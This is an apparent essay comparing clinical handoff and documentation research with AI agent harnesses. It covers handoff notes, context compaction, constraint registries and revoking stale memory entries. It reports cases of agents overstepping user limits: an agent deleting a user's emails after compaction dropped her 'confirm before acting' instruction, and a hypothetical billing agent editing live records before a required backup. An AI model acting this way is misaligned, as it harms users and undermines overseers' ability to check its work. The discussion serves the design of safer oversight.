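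A larger follow-up found a bigger effect with weaker measurements. Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, coached 32 hospitals for about 18 months, this time including adult wards. The share of written handoffs that usually or always had all the key elements rose from 10% to 74%. Junior doctors reported 47% fewer cases of patients harmed by a bad handoff. However, nobody checked their reports against medical records, and the doctors knew that their hospital had adopted a new method meant to prevent such cases. Only 59% returned the survey. The organisers also chose the 32 hospitals from 80 applicants, partly for the strength of their teams.

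Several of the researchers hold shares in a company that trains hospitals in I-PASS. They designed the study before the company existed and gave the analysis to statisticians with no stake in the company, which reduces the worry about bias in the calculations. Neither step addresses the more basic problem that all 32 hospitals got the coaching and the form together.

### Randomised trials are less encouraging

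McCarthy and colleagues reviewed ten years of research on handoffs between shifts. They judged with moderate certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and harm, and with low certainty that SBAR (situation, background, assessment, recommendation) does. Most of the evidence comes from teaching hospitals, according to *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality report on which their article is based. Only four of the 13 studies were randomised, and three of those found no clear benefit to patients.

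One of these trials tested the complete I-PASS programme, with training, observation and feedback, in six Argentine children's intensive care units. The units adopted the programme at different times, in random order. Handoffs became more complete, but the rate of preventable harm was 60.4 per 1,000 patient-days both with and without the programme. The 95% interval runs from 26% less harm to 34% more, so a modest benefit is possible, but the interval narrowly excludes the 30% reduction seen in the nine North American hospitals.

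Tam, Nijjar and colleagues (2018) randomised 18 medical teams in Vancouver for *Structured patient handoff on an internal medicine ward*. Half of the teams got a 45-minute lesson, a pocket card with the mnemonic, and a fixed time and quiet place for handoffs. These teams handed over a third more patients to the night doctor, and night doctors ordered more tests and treatments for their patients. But reviewers found errors in the care of 4.8% of the patients these teams handed over, compared with 4.1% for the other teams. The whole trial had only 20 such errors, so it could easily have missed a real improvement. Tam and colleagues also object to the before-and-after design of the nine-hospital study, because other changes in those hospitals could have lowered the error rate during the same months.

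A German trial comes closest to testing a form by itself. Doctors on seven intensive care wards used a small tablet that showed a handoff checklist during some periods and a dummy checklist, about matters such as vaccinations and insurance, during others. The dummy made it less likely that any improvement would come just from being studied. Across 1,038 admissions, deaths, length of stay and returns to intensive care did not differ significantly. These are not very sensitive measures, since a single handoff decides whether a patient survives in few cases, and the doctors had received only brief instructions.

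Studies of surgical wards give a similar impression. More than a quarter of the 41 studies in *Daily handover in surgery*, a review of research up to 2023, tested a handover document alone, without training or other changes. Nearly all the studies used a before-and-after design, and most provided weak evidence. *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) found that doctors were still following the I-PASS format 18 months after training, but that readmissions hadn't changed significantly.

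We can therefore be fairly confident that a well-taught form changes what doctors tell each other. PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) summarises pooled results that also show doctors passing on more information, although they still leave things out. A benefit to patients is plausible but much less certain, and there is almost no evidence that the form benefits them without the training. This matters for agents because a harness can enforce a form without any workshops or posters, so an agent's handoff may resemble the German tablet more than the nine-hospital programme.

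Tam and colleagues suggest that better handoffs made little difference in Vancouver partly because the night doctors were experienced and could read the chart and examine the patient themselves. An agent can likewise inspect the files its predecessor left, but this takes work.

### Coding agents that inherit unfinished work

KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, set out to measure that work. They chose 75 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in public software projects, with tests to check each repair. People would need between 15 minutes and four hours for each of these tasks. An agent running Qwen3.6-27B, a small open model, started every task, and KC and Budathoki interrupted it at up to three points:

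- after its first edit to the program's source code
- after the first test result that followed an edit
- after the first edit that followed a failed test

Only 31 of the runs reached the last of these points, which gives 181 interruptions. At each one, KC and Budathoki froze the files and gave them, with the original task, to four separate successors. One successor received nothing else, while the other three also received the raw transcript, a free-text summary or structured notes, respectively. They did this with three successor models (Qwen again, Gemma and Devstral), for a total of 2,172 runs. Because all the successors at a given interruption started from identical files, this experiment isolates the effect of the handoff far better than any of the hospital studies.

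The structured notes combined entries from the harness with entries from the predecessor's model:

| Filled in by the harness | Filled in by the model |
|---|---|
| Whether the code has changed | Understanding of the problem |
| Source files changed | Work completed |
| Other files left behind | Evidence observed |
| Latest test command | Failures observed |
| Latest test evidence | Remaining uncertainty |
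| Test outcome since the last edit | How to undo the changes |
| Whether the task still needs work | Recommended next action |

The structured handoff has no field for the user's limits. The successor always received the original task word for word, so the experiment can't show what happens when a limit is lost in the handoff.

KC and Budathoki counted each action by the successor and each tool result as a step. The table gives the median number of steps, the share of tasks that passed the official tests, and the median length of the opening prompt in characters.

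| What the successor received | Opening prompt | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 7,200 | 99 steps, 46.4% solved | 49 steps, 42.5% | 175 steps, 34.3% |
| Files and raw transcript | 87,000 | 41 steps, 52.5% | 21 steps, 49.2% | 73 steps, 49.2% |
| Files and free-text summary | 9,800 | 53 steps, 51.4% | 33 steps, 44.2% | 123 steps, 43.6% |
| Files and structured notes | 10,000 | 55 steps, 50.8% | 39 steps, 43.6% | 125 steps, 44.8% |

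Giving successors some account of the earlier work clearly saved effort. Compared with no history, the raw transcript cut their median steps by 57–59%, and the two kinds of notes cut them by 20–46%. Successors also processed 42–63% less text over the whole run, even though the transcript made the opening prompt twelve times as long. Successors without any history spent many extra turns rereading files and repeating tests.

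The result held up when KC and Budathoki repeated 40 of the Qwen handoffs three times each. They also had Gemma and Devstral start the tasks. In all nine pairings of predecessor and successor, the successor again took fewer steps with the raw transcript than with the files alone.

Structured notes did no better than free text. Results were almost the same for Qwen and Devstral, and Gemma needed slightly more steps with the structured version. The structured notes may even have had an unfair advantage, because one field showed whether the task still needed work. If the harness used the official tests to fill in that field, it gave successors a hint that no real predecessor could provide. Fletcher found much the same thing in 1974, when doctors read the same facts in two formats. Dividing a note into fields seems to add little if the writer has the same evidence and about the same amount of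 space.

### How much the notes helped with the task itself

Gains in tasks solved were smaller and less consistent. The raw transcript produced a statistically significant gain for all three successors, but notes produced one only for Devstral, which was the weakest of the three when given only the files.

Much of Devstral's gain came from breaking fewer of its predecessor's fixes. At 61 of the 181 interruptions, the predecessor had already fixed the problem. Devstral broke 14 of these fixes when it had only the files and one when it had a free-text summary. Breaking fewer fixes accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with summaries and 10 of the 19 it solved with structured notes.

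In 110 interruptions, the work was simply unfinished. Successors given only the files completed 14% to 24% of these tasks, and no model exceeded 28% with any kind of history. Gemma did very slightly worse with either kind of notes than with none. A good handoff evidently couldn't compensate when a task was too hard for the model. All three successors were small models by 2026 standards, and stronger ones might have finished more of the tasks with or without notes.

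A record of the previous agent's work helped most when the new agent took over after a failed test. Devstral solved 6 of the 31 tasks from that point when it had only the files, and 12 when it also had the raw transcript or a summary. The files contain the latest code, but they don't show which tests the previous agent ran, what failed, or why it made its last edit. In the billing job, the new agent could find the six lines added to copy_invoices.py, but it would have to guess why those lines put euros into 416 invoices.

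Individual cases show how a fixed form can help or hurt. In a task from the documentation program Sphinx, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. The notes identified the bug and the relevant test, and recorded the predecessor's doubts about its partial repair. In a task from the testing tool pytest, the structured notes left it unclear whether the tests had passed, and that successor failed while those with the transcript or the summary succeeded. In another Sphinx task, only the successor with the raw transcript succeeded. Each successor tried each handoff only once in the main study, so luck may explain some of these differences.

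The transcript's success would be hard to repeat in long jobs. The median opening prompt with a transcript was 87,000 characters, or about 29 pages, and the median working session that Pakhomov and Nijkamp measured was more than a hundred times as long. For a four-day migration, the realistic choice is between different kinds of notes, perhaps with access to the stored transcript for details.

KC and Budathoki write that fixed fields make a handoff "easier to inspect, filter, and reuse". That may be true, but they didn't measure it. They counted steps, tokens and passed tests, and didn't ask any person or model to find a mistake in the notes. They also left the work of writing the notes out of the successor's totals. An overseer who wants fields rather than prose will need another reason, such as being able to see that "Remaining uncertainty" is empty.

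### When the successor is the same agent

An agent whose context has filled up has to hand the job over to itself. Pakhomov and Nijkamp studied a version of this problem with the chain of 120 files described earlier, in a test they call CONTINUE. The agent has to add up the numbers in the files. In the main comparison, each method got 30 attempts:

| What the agent saw at each step | Correct totals | Cost per run |
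|---|---|---|
| Its full history | 8 of 30 | $7.13 |
| Its full history, with an instruction to keep notes | 30 of 30 | $0.97 |
| The computed view and the last five steps | 30 of 30 | $1.59 |

The computed view, which the harness builds by fixed rules, replaced everything older than the last five steps, so this was a real handoff. The agent that kept notes could still see its whole history, so its perfect score doesn't prove that notes alone would have been enough. In a smaller test that provides better evidence, Pakhomov and Nijkamp hid all tool results more than five steps old and left only the agent's notes from the earlier steps, and the agent got all ten totals right.

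The costs in the table aren't a fair comparison of the methods. Model providers charge much less for text they have recently processed, and the full-history version sent its text in a form that couldn't get this discount. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp changed the form, the cost fell to about $1.06 per run, but the history was no more useful to the agent, which got all ten totals wrong.

### A running total for accuracy, a short context for cost

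The computed view is much shorter than the full history and includes a running total calculated by the harness. To separate the two effects, Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested the agent with the full history plus the total, and with a short view that listed every number but no total. These figures come from several rounds of the 120-file test, so they differ slightly from the main result.

| | Running total included | No running total |
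|---|---|---|
| Full history | 10 of 10 correct, $7.63 | 7 of 30 correct, $7.49 |
| Short view | 29 of 30 correct, $1.77 | 4 of 10 correct, $2.14 |

In each row, agents usually fail without the total and nearly always succeed with it. In each column, a short view cuts the cost by more than two thirds. The agent with the short list of numbers had all the information it needed but still made mistakes when adding them up at the end.

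Even the computed view was more than this task required. A 15-line program that kept a running total and showed it to the agent alongside the last five steps got ten out of ten, at $0.67 per run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp accept that the rest of their system has to be justified by its help to the overseer and the audit trail it leaves.

They also tried retrieval, in which the harness stores the whole history and brings back the ten earlier steps most similar to the current one. It failed in all ten runs. Retrieval works when a few old steps matter more than the others, but a sum needs all 120 numbers, so ten steps are too few however they are ranked.

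Rolling summaries also did badly, especially short ones. With a limit of about 400 words, the agent failed all three attempts at 30 files and all three at 60. Without the limit, it succeeded in three of five attempts at 30 files and four of five at 60, but only three of ten at 120. The limit made the summary drop numbers without warning, as an early version of the computed view had done. A maximum length for a handoff note could have the same effect.

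The agent needed none of these remedies on short jobs. With 30 files, it succeeded ten times out of ten both with its full history and with the computed view.

### Tasks where the order matters

The computed view works only if its designer chose the right thing to calculate. The harness's plain sum didn't help on the earlier task of alternately adding and subtracting the numbers. With 60 files, the agent succeeded in three of ten runs using the computed view and six of ten using its full history, a difference small enough to be chance. With 120 files, it failed every run using either one.

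On this task, an agent that kept its own notes got all five totals right with 60 files and nine of ten with 120. It could read the instructions and write down whatever running figure they called for, whereas the harness could only keep the kind of total that someone had programmed in advance.

A billing job contains both kinds of fact. The number of invoices copied doesn't depend on the order in which the agent copies them, so the harness can keep count. But a customer's current payment method depends on which change came last, which a count of the changes doesn't reveal. The agent could write "customer 5512 moved from card to direct debit in March; ignore the card" so that its successor knows which account to charge. If the agent had mixed up the order of the dates, its successor would charge the wrong account.

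## Does writing a problem down make it more likely to be fixed?

The next agent can learn about the problem with the 416 invoices from a handoff note, but the note doesn't correct any bills. Somebody has to notice a problem, list it, keep track of it during other work, act on it and close it, and any of these steps can fail. Medical researchers have studied most of these steps, though seldom more than one or two at a time.

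### Patients whose problem is on the list

In 1976, Simborg and colleagues found that doctors followed up a problem more often if it was on the patient's problem list. Hartung and colleagues (2005) found something similar among 180 patients with confirmed heart failure. Of those whose list mentioned the condition, 92% had a prescription for an ACE inhibitor or an ARB, two related types of heart drug, compared with 77% of the others. But listing made no difference to prescriptions for beta-blockers, another standard treatment, or for certain painkillers and blood-pressure drugs that such patients should generally avoid. If listing heart failure reminded doctors of it, they should also have prescribed fewer of the drugs to avoid.

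Two studies by Jolly and colleagues and one by Samal and colleagues found chronic kidney disease on the problem lists of only 11% to 16% of the patients who had it. The largest, from 2014, covered 25,742 patients. After doctors listed the disease, the share of patients who saw a kidney specialist rose to 22%, while among unlisted patients it fell to 10%. Listed patients also got more of the recommended tests and drugs, but their risk of death or kidney failure was not significantly different. Among Samal's primary care patients, the gaps between listed and unlisted patients were small even for tests. Of the listed patients, 47% had their urine checked for protein, compared with 40% of the rest.

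Software can find some of the missing entries. Carpenter and Gorman (2002) compared 2,221 hospital patients' drugs with their problem lists and found a mismatch in 11% of the records. A manual review confirmed nine in ten of these. Some came from new cases of diabetes that nobody had written down, and others from drugs that a doctor had ordered for the wrong patient. A harness could run a similar check on an agent. If the agent added six lines to copy_invoices.py and no open problem explained them, that would be a good reason to ask what it had found.

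### Severity and attentive doctors

Most of these comparisons are hard to interpret because doctors don't choose at random which problems to list. In Hartung's study, patients whose disease was listed had slightly weaker hearts than the others, and doctors may have both listed the disease and prescribed the drugs because these patients were sicker. A careful doctor is also more likely to do both. In either case, listing the disease in another patient's chart might not change that patient's treatment.

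Comparing patients whose problem was written down with those whose problem wasn't can be misleading. In a study of 22,857 obese adults, Raiszadeh and colleagues (2012) found that 18% had obesity on their problem lists. Over two years, 6.4% of the listed patients died, compared with 11.4% of the unlisted ones. Listing obesity can hardly have made that much difference in two years, especially as the listed patients tended to be heavier. Perhaps doctors listed it mainly for patients who had nothing more urgent wrong with them.

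Comparing the same hospital before and after a change avoids some of this trouble. Switz did this in the short 1976 anaemia study described earlier and found no appreciable change in care.

### A trial that changed the list

Baer and colleagues (2016) came closest to testing the list itself. They randomly assigned 23 primary care clinics in Massachusetts to keep their usual electronic record or to get new features that alerted doctors to overweight patients, helped them add the diagnosis to the problem list and suggested treatments. In the clinics with the new features, the share of these patients with the diagnosis on their list rose from 37% to 71%. In the other clinics it fell from 16% to 8%. The 34-point rise is too large to dismiss, although the groups started unusually far apart for a randomised trial.

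*Electronic health records tools for treating obesity among adult patients* (Ghosh, Gudzune and Schwartz, 2025) reports no significant difference between the two groups in nutritional counselling, prescriptions for weight-loss drugs, or weight after six or twelve months. Accounts of the trial give different weight figures, but in all of them the groups differed by at most half a pound after a year. Patients at the clinics with the new features were somewhat more likely to remember discussing weight loss with their doctor (61% versus 54%), though only a quarter of those surveyed replied. The doctors found the features cumbersome and wanted fewer clicks and reminders.

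The trial doesn't show that lists are useless, because losing weight takes months of effort from the patient and a busy doctor can't do much about it in ten minutes. Entries seem to do more when the next step is small and definite, such as ordering a missed test. Abughali and colleagues (2014) had staff use the problem list and electronic reminders to flag babies whose mothers had hepatitis C. The share of babies who got the right test rose from 8% to 50%, and the team found five infections, though a before-and-after study like this is weaker evidence than a trial.

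How the reminder works also matters. Sha and colleagues (2019) tried several ways of prompting an emergency department to test for HIV:

| Prompt | HIV tests per month |
|---|---|
| None | 93 |
| An alert that staff had to answer before continuing | 543 |
| A reminder that staff could ignore | 222 |
| A link to orders for a routine blood count | 654 |

The number fell when the alert became optional and rose again when the test became part of something staff were already doing, so a general rise in interest in HIV can't easily explain the pattern. A harness could use the same methods by blocking Saturday's switch until every open problem has an answer, or by attaching the question about currencies to a report that the finance team already reads.

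Ghosh and colleagues describe another approach, in which clinics set aside whole visits for weight management. In the first pilot, patients lost 7.3% of their weight, compared with 2.3% in a comparison group. There was no significant difference in a second pilot. The first pilot included hormone specialists as well as primary care doctors, so expertise may have mattered as much as time.

*Problem-Oriented Electronic Health Records and Patient Clinical Outcomes*, a 2025 scoping review, covers 38 studies of Weed's methods in electronic records. Thirty reported changes in what doctors did, such as prescribing or screening, and 17 examined patient outcomes. The review concludes that the methods may improve both, but describes the evidence as "limited and heterogeneous". Most of the studies were observational or described local improvement projects, and a third didn't report how often doctors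 used the features. The evidence suggests that listing a problem makes a simple response somewhat more likely. It may also improve patient outcomes, but this is unproven.

### How a limit disappears

A limit stays in an agent's context only if it survives compaction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied how compaction affects "side constraints", which are instructions about how to do a task that apply throughout the work. The billing job's backup rule is an example.

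The first experiment imitated an incident from February 2026, in which an agent deleted emails belonging to Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, after she had told it to confirm before acting. In the experiment, a user asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the transcript passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not approve any deletions.

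The agent deleted nothing in any of the 100 sessions before compaction, but deleted emails in 30 of them afterwards. The summary kept the user's instruction in only 25 sessions. The agent deleted emails in two of those, compared with 28 of the 75 sessions where the instruction was missing. It was doing the job its summary described, which was to delete unwanted emails, and had not decided to disobey.

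The researchers then built a larger test, ConPACT. They inserted 15 constraints into long chats, tool-using sessions and research sessions, and checked whether each constraint survived compaction. The summaries kept 17% of the constraints on average. They did worst on long chats with many turns, and they kept preferences about the answer more often than instructions about how to work. No method kept more than 28.6% of 126 constraints that people had written in real software requests.

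Users can slightly improve the odds that a summariser keeps an instruction. Calling the instruction "an important constraint" raised retention from 9% to 22% with one summariser and from 24% to 38% with another. Later instructions also tended to survive better, so the billing job's Friday rule, which is on line 1, is more likely to be lost. Even a summariser told to look for constraints kept fewer than 40% of those in the chats.

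Keeping constraints in a separate list worked far better. A small model read each message from the user and copied any constraints into a registry, while the summariser worked as usual. The harness then added the registry to the end of every summary. This preserved 90% to 95% of the constraints. When a model had to choose between two answers, one of which broke the constraint, it picked the permitted one about 54% of the time with the summary alone and 93% to 96% with the registry.

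Most of the summarisers were small open models, and the strongest, GPT-5.4-mini, kept between 7% and 98% of constraints depending on the setting, so the best current models may lose fewer constraints than the average suggests. Many of the long sessions were also made by joining shorter ones. Neither point weakens the case for a registry much, because copying a sentence is easier than judging whether it will matter later. But an agent can still ignore a limit that is in its context. When the user in the email experiment repeated the instruction right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions.

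### The backup rule, lost and kept

Suppose the harness compacts the billing transcript at 09:12 on Friday. At 11:00 the finance team replies that 390 of the 416 invoices are in euros and 26 are in Swiss francs. The agent now has the currency of every invoice, and the tidiest fix is to fill in the empty fields in both databases.

| | Limit lost | Limit kept |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent has after compaction | A summary of progress and open problems | The same summary, then "No change to live customer records before the backup on Friday, 22:00" |
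| Friday, 11:20 | Fills in 416 live records and corrects the new database | Corrects the 26 Swiss invoices in the new database only |
| If the repair contains a mistake | It damages live records, with no fresh backup | The live records are untouched |
| Friday, 22:30 | Has nothing left to do | Fills in the live records, with a backup to fall back on |

On Friday afternoon, an overseer would probably prefer the record on the left because its problem is closed, while the one on the right still has an open entry marked "waiting for the backup". The overseer can see that the first agent broke a rule only if the rule is still written down, so the registry protects the overseer's ability to check the work as well as the work itself.

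### Carrying failures forward

An agent can also notice a problem and fail to act on it. Ma and colleagues describe a task in which the agent had to collect evidence from Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic. In an ordinary harness, the agent recognised that a dialog box had stopped responding, then kept returning to it for more than 400 steps. The observation was in its transcript, but nothing prompted the agent to try something else.

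In LongHorizon-Harness, where a separate auditor has to confirm progress, Ma and colleagues had the manager record the failed attempt and list the evidence still missing. Each later executor worked on part of what remained in a new conversation instead of continuing the stalled one. The score rose from 0.59 to 0.92.

An open entry can also help keep steps in the right order. Another task required screenshots of a spreadsheet's errors before and after a repair. The agent in the ordinary harness began the repair too early and destroyed the evidence it needed. When the missing screenshots were marked as pending, the next executor took them first, and the score rose from 0.45 to 0.87.

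The gains extended beyond selected cases. On WeaveBench, a set of 114 tasks that combine graphical programs with typed commands, the same model completed 51.8% of tasks in the ordinary harness and 80.7% in the new one. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, went from about 20% to about 35% on 34 long desktop tasks. However, the new harness added an auditor, fresh contexts and repeated attempts along with the list of unresolved work, and nobody has tested the list on its own. The harness also helped less with short analytical problems, where recording a problem as unsolved doesn't give the model the skill to solve it, and some scores fell.

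### When people edit the plan

Overseers can try to correct an agent before it acts by changing its plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent running on GPT-3.5. The agent drafted plans for six simulated errands, such as exchanging currency, setting alarms and booking a trip. Three plans were sound and three had flaws. Some participants could add, delete, split or rewrite steps, while others had to accept the plan. Separately, some could approve or correct each action as the agent carried it out.

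Editing helped with one flawed plan. The currency plan put two transactions in a single step, so the agent made only one of them. Nobody who had to accept the plan got the right result, but 10% to 13% of those who could edit it did. That rate is still poor, given that anyone could have fixed the mistake by splitting the step.

Editing also damaged good plans. The plan for the alarms was perfect as drafted, and the agent succeeded 95% of the time when it carried out that plan without supervision. After participants edited the plan, the success rate fell to 75%. Across all six tasks, editing slightly lowered the average quality of the plans. It also did not make people better at judging which plans to trust. Participants who couldn't edit trusted the flawed plans between 79% and 97% of the time, presumably because the steps sounded reasonable.

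Correcting actions during the run helped more in one case. The trip plan was sound, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. With an unedited plan, the agent succeeded 6% of the time alone and 23% of the time when people could step in. They could see a specific wrong choice and compare it with the user's request.

GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the participants were paid online workers who had to learn a planning format in a few minutes. A database manager would know the billing job much better. Still, the results are a reason to ask overseers for facts the agent lacks, such as which currency a customer pays in, before inviting them to rewrite its steps.

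### Withdrawing a wrong entry

Sooner or later, something on the record turns out to be wrong, like the thyroid cancer on Schreiner's problem list. Adding the correct fact underneath isn't enough, because the agent may read the old entry and act on it. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated tasks where the right way to do something changed partway through. After a full reversal, a program with no memory succeeded 31% of the time, one that kept every old entry succeeded 21% of the time, and one using TEPA, which takes contradicted entries out of use, succeeded 95% of the time.

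TEPA gives each entry a key, which identifies what the entry is about, and a value, which is the current claim. New evidence with the same key and a different value counts as a contradiction. The system tracks its confidence in each entry:

```
confidence = (confirmations + 1) / (confirmations + contradictions + 2)
```

It revokes an entry whose confidence falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. By that rule alone, an entry with ten confirmations would survive 24 contradictions. A second rule, based only on recent results, therefore revokes any entry that succeeded no more than a third of the time. Revoked entries go to an archive that is excluded from the agent's ordinary searches but remains available to auditors.

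The 95% comes from tasks in which fixed programs made the decisions and every entry had a clean key, so a live agent would probably do worse. Counting contradictions also works better for noisy evidence, such as whether a tool worked, than for a statement from someone who knows. If the finance team says that 26 invoices are in Swiss francs, the harness should act on that without waiting for confirmation.

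Archiving is better than deleting because an outdated entry can still be useful for answering questions about the past. *PACMI* (2026) makes this point about records that newer ones have replaced. For example, an auditor who asks on Sunday why Thursday's draft bills were all in euros needs to find the guess the agent was working from.

The hardest part is finding everything that depends on the wrong entry. *Memories That Outlive Their Reasons* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that publishes software. The agent checks a library and records that it passed. The library uses a model verified with a security key. Weeks later, the user mentions that the key has been revoked. When the user then asks the agent to publish the library, the agent finds the old "passed" entry, which was true when it was written but doesn't mention the key, and publishes the library.

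The Tether system adds a field to each verdict that lists what the verdict depends on. An item passes only if its own check holds and everything it depends on passes too. Before the agent reads a verdict, the harness follows these links through the whole store. If it finds a failure in any direct or indirect dependency, it changes "passed" to "unsettled", and the agent has to check again. The idea goes back to the truth maintenance systems of the 1970s, which stored the reasons for each conclusion so that a program could retract the conclusion when a reason failed.

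In simulated histories, an agent with an ordinary memory published 62% of the items that had failed because of a problem earlier in the chain. With Tether, it published 0.3% of them and ran 37% fewer checks than an agent that verified everything. Discarding every verdict after any failure was equally safe but needed 32% more checks than Tether. Tether depends on recording each link when the agent reaches the verdict. When the user described the links in a separate session from the checks, the agent published between 9% and 22% of the failing items.

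The evidence pointers in the billing record could do the same job if they linked to other entries as well as to lines of the transcript. After the reply from the finance team, the harness could follow them backwards:

| Entry | What it rests on | Status on Friday at 11:00 |
|---|---|---|
| Both databases hold 1,204,967 invoices | Two counts | Still verified |
| The 416 invoices are in euros | The agent's guess | Revoked, and archived with the reason |
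| 390 are in euros and 26 in Swiss francs | The finance team's reply | Current |
| The draft bills show the right amounts | The agent's guess about euros | Unsettled; check again |

"Unsettled" is a better label than "false" because models sometimes confuse the two. *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026) describes logic puzzles in which researchers withdrew a fact that a conclusion had depended on. In one, two models correctly found that nothing now supported the conclusion, but then answered that it was false. In another, models missed a second line of reasoning that still proved the conclusion. These were the puzzles that the most models got wrong, so they don't show how common the mistake is. But a billing agent that made it would remove the euros from all 416 invoices, including the 390 that happened to be correct.

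## How often does the record say something that did not happen?

A harness can withdraw a false entry only after somebody has found it. A checker can find false entries by starting with an entry and looking for the event behind it, and missing entries by starting with an event and looking for its entry. Medical researchers have done both, using hidden microphones, cameras and observers, and the error rates they found depend heavily on whether they started with entries or events.

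### Clinical notes and recordings of the same visit

In *How accurate is the medical record?*, Saul Weiner, Wang and colleagues (2020) checked doctors' notes for both false entries and omissions. Actors posing as patients visited 36 doctors and secretly recorded 105 appointments, and the researchers compared the recordings with the notes. Nine in ten notes had at least one error. Michael Weiner, Flanagan and colleagues (2024), a different team, give the 2020 study's totals in *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation*: the notes contained 181 findings that never occurred and left out 455 that did. That is an average of 1.7 false entries and 4.3 omissions per note.

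Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior*, put trained observers in the room as well as recorders. The observers could see what audio can't show, such as a doctor silently looking into a patient's throat. They followed nine junior emergency doctors through 180 visits at two teaching hospitals. The doctors were told only that this was a time-and-motion study.

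The review of systems in an emergency note lists which of 14 body systems the doctor asked about. The median note listed all 14, but the median recording supported only five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of these entries. For physical examinations, observers confirmed 53.2% of the entries they could check. They couldn't check about 16% of all examination entries, because a phrase like "respirations unlabored" doesn't imply any action an observer could see.

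False entries were much more common for parts of the body that had little to do with the complaint. This table shows how many of the recorded examinations the observers did not see:

| Reason for visit | Ears, nose and throat | Heart and lungs | Abdomen and genitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ear, nose or throat trouble | 0 of 8 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 5 |
| Chest pain or breathlessness | 22 of 26 | 4 of 38 | 13 of 39 |
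| Abdominal or urinary trouble | 27 of 33 | 8 of 45 | 3 of 55 |

Doctors treating stomach pain nearly always examined the abdomen, but they also recorded ear, nose and throat examinations that usually hadn't taken place. The false entries are therefore less dangerous than the overall rate suggests. However, a reviewer who checks only the important examinations will think the whole note is far more reliable than it is.

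Ten of the twelve observers were undergraduates, who may have missed a quick examination, and a doctor could have gone back to the bedside without them. But when a symptom could belong to several body systems, Berdahl and colleagues counted it in the doctor's favour. Three of the original twelve doctors also withdrew their data, citing privacy, once they learned the study's real purpose. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, and they come from a single training programme. Still, what the observers missed can hardly explain the gap between 14 systems recorded and five confirmed.

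Michael Weiner's team filmed 49 ordinary visits to clinics for US military veterans. Close to half of the notes from these visits contained something that the transcript should have confirmed but didn't. Reviewers who had the transcripts still rated the notes' accuracy at 4.0 out of 5 on average. A note can evidently get a high rating even if it includes a good deal that never happened, which is another reason to be careful with the grading studies described earlier.

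The same notes left out a lot, especially what patients brought up themselves. When the clinician raised a social or emotional issue, 92% of the notes covered it, compared with 45% when the patient raised one.

Treloar, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in transcription*, filmed 135 surgical ward rounds in Australia and had a senior clinician pick out the points that could seriously affect a patient's progress if nobody wrote them down. Of 1,230 such points, the notes recorded 67.6% correctly, contradicted 4.1% and omitted 28.3%. Some of the contradictions were serious. A surgeon said to take a urinary drain out, but the note read "Catheter and drain to stay insitu". A patient said she still felt nauseous, but the note read "Denies nausea or vomiting".

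Treloar and colleagues looked up each spoken point in the note, so they could find entries that contradicted the conversation but not entries with no basis in it, such as an invented throat examination. The 4.1% therefore does not show that surgical notes contain far fewer false entries than emergency notes.

*Are there valid proxy measures of clinical behaviour?* (2009) reviewed earlier comparisons and also found that omissions were more common than false entries. In one comparison, the records showed only 31% of the smoking advice and 29% of the alcohol advice that doctors gave, and they hardly ever showed advice that doctors hadn't given. Doctors have to remember to write advice down, whereas software can add a normal throat examination to the record on its own.

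### How templates and copied text produce false entries

In the veterans' clinics, a clinician who chooses a template gets ready-made text, such as a normal physical examination, along with lists of diagnoses, drugs and test results from the existing chart. The clinician is supposed to delete or change whatever isn't true of today's patient. If the clinician is interrupted or in a hurry, the unedited sentences stay, and later readers can't distinguish them from sentences written after an examination.

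A single phrase can also add many unsupported entries to a record. In Berdahl and colleagues' study, 97 of 177 notes said that all other systems were negative, which counts as a claim to have asked about all 14 body systems. When the researchers counted only the systems that doctors had listed by name, the share they could confirm rose from 38.5% to 54.2%. The phrase therefore accounts for part of the problem, but the recordings still did not confirm nearly half of the entries that doctors had listed individually. Human scribes made little difference. Recordings confirmed 37% of the entries in visits with a scribe and 40% in visits without one.

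Copied text produces entries that used to be true. On one of the filmed ward rounds, the surgeon told a patient that the previous day's ERCP, a procedure on the bile ducts, had gone well. The note for the day of the round read "For ERCP and likely stenting today". Treloar and colleagues don't say how this happened, but copying the previous day's plan would produce the same entry.

Some doctors also knowingly write down things they haven't seen. AHRQ PSNet's *Questionable hospital chart documentation practices by physicians* (2011) summarises a survey in which more than half of the doctors had engaged in practices such as recording information they hadn't obtained themselves or writing notes on patients they hadn't examined. An entry based on a colleague's examination may still be true, but the next reader will take it for a second, independent observation.

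Hospital templates mark everything as normal by default, so leaving an entry unchanged creates a claim. The better agent harnesses do the opposite. Every item on Anthropic's feature list starts as failing, and Ma and colleagues start every requirement as pending, so an entry that the agent doesn't update understates its progress. A designer who pre-fills "Risks: none" or "Tests: passed" in a task-state record would recreate the hospital's problem.

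### Notes that a model drafts from a recording

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note. It is the closest clinical counterpart to a model that turns an agent's transcript into a task-state record. Researchers testing a scribe have to decide which kind of error to count.

*Using ChatGPT-4 to Create Structured Medical Notes From Audio Recordings* (2024) tested the model on 14 simulated visits performed by trained actors. Two clinical experts used the transcripts to list the facts that a note should contain. ChatGPT-4 then received each transcript with a one-line request for a SOAP note. Such a list makes omissions easy to count, but it is less useful for catching findings that the model invented, because the experts would have had no reason to list them. Finding those requires checking each statement in the note against the transcript.

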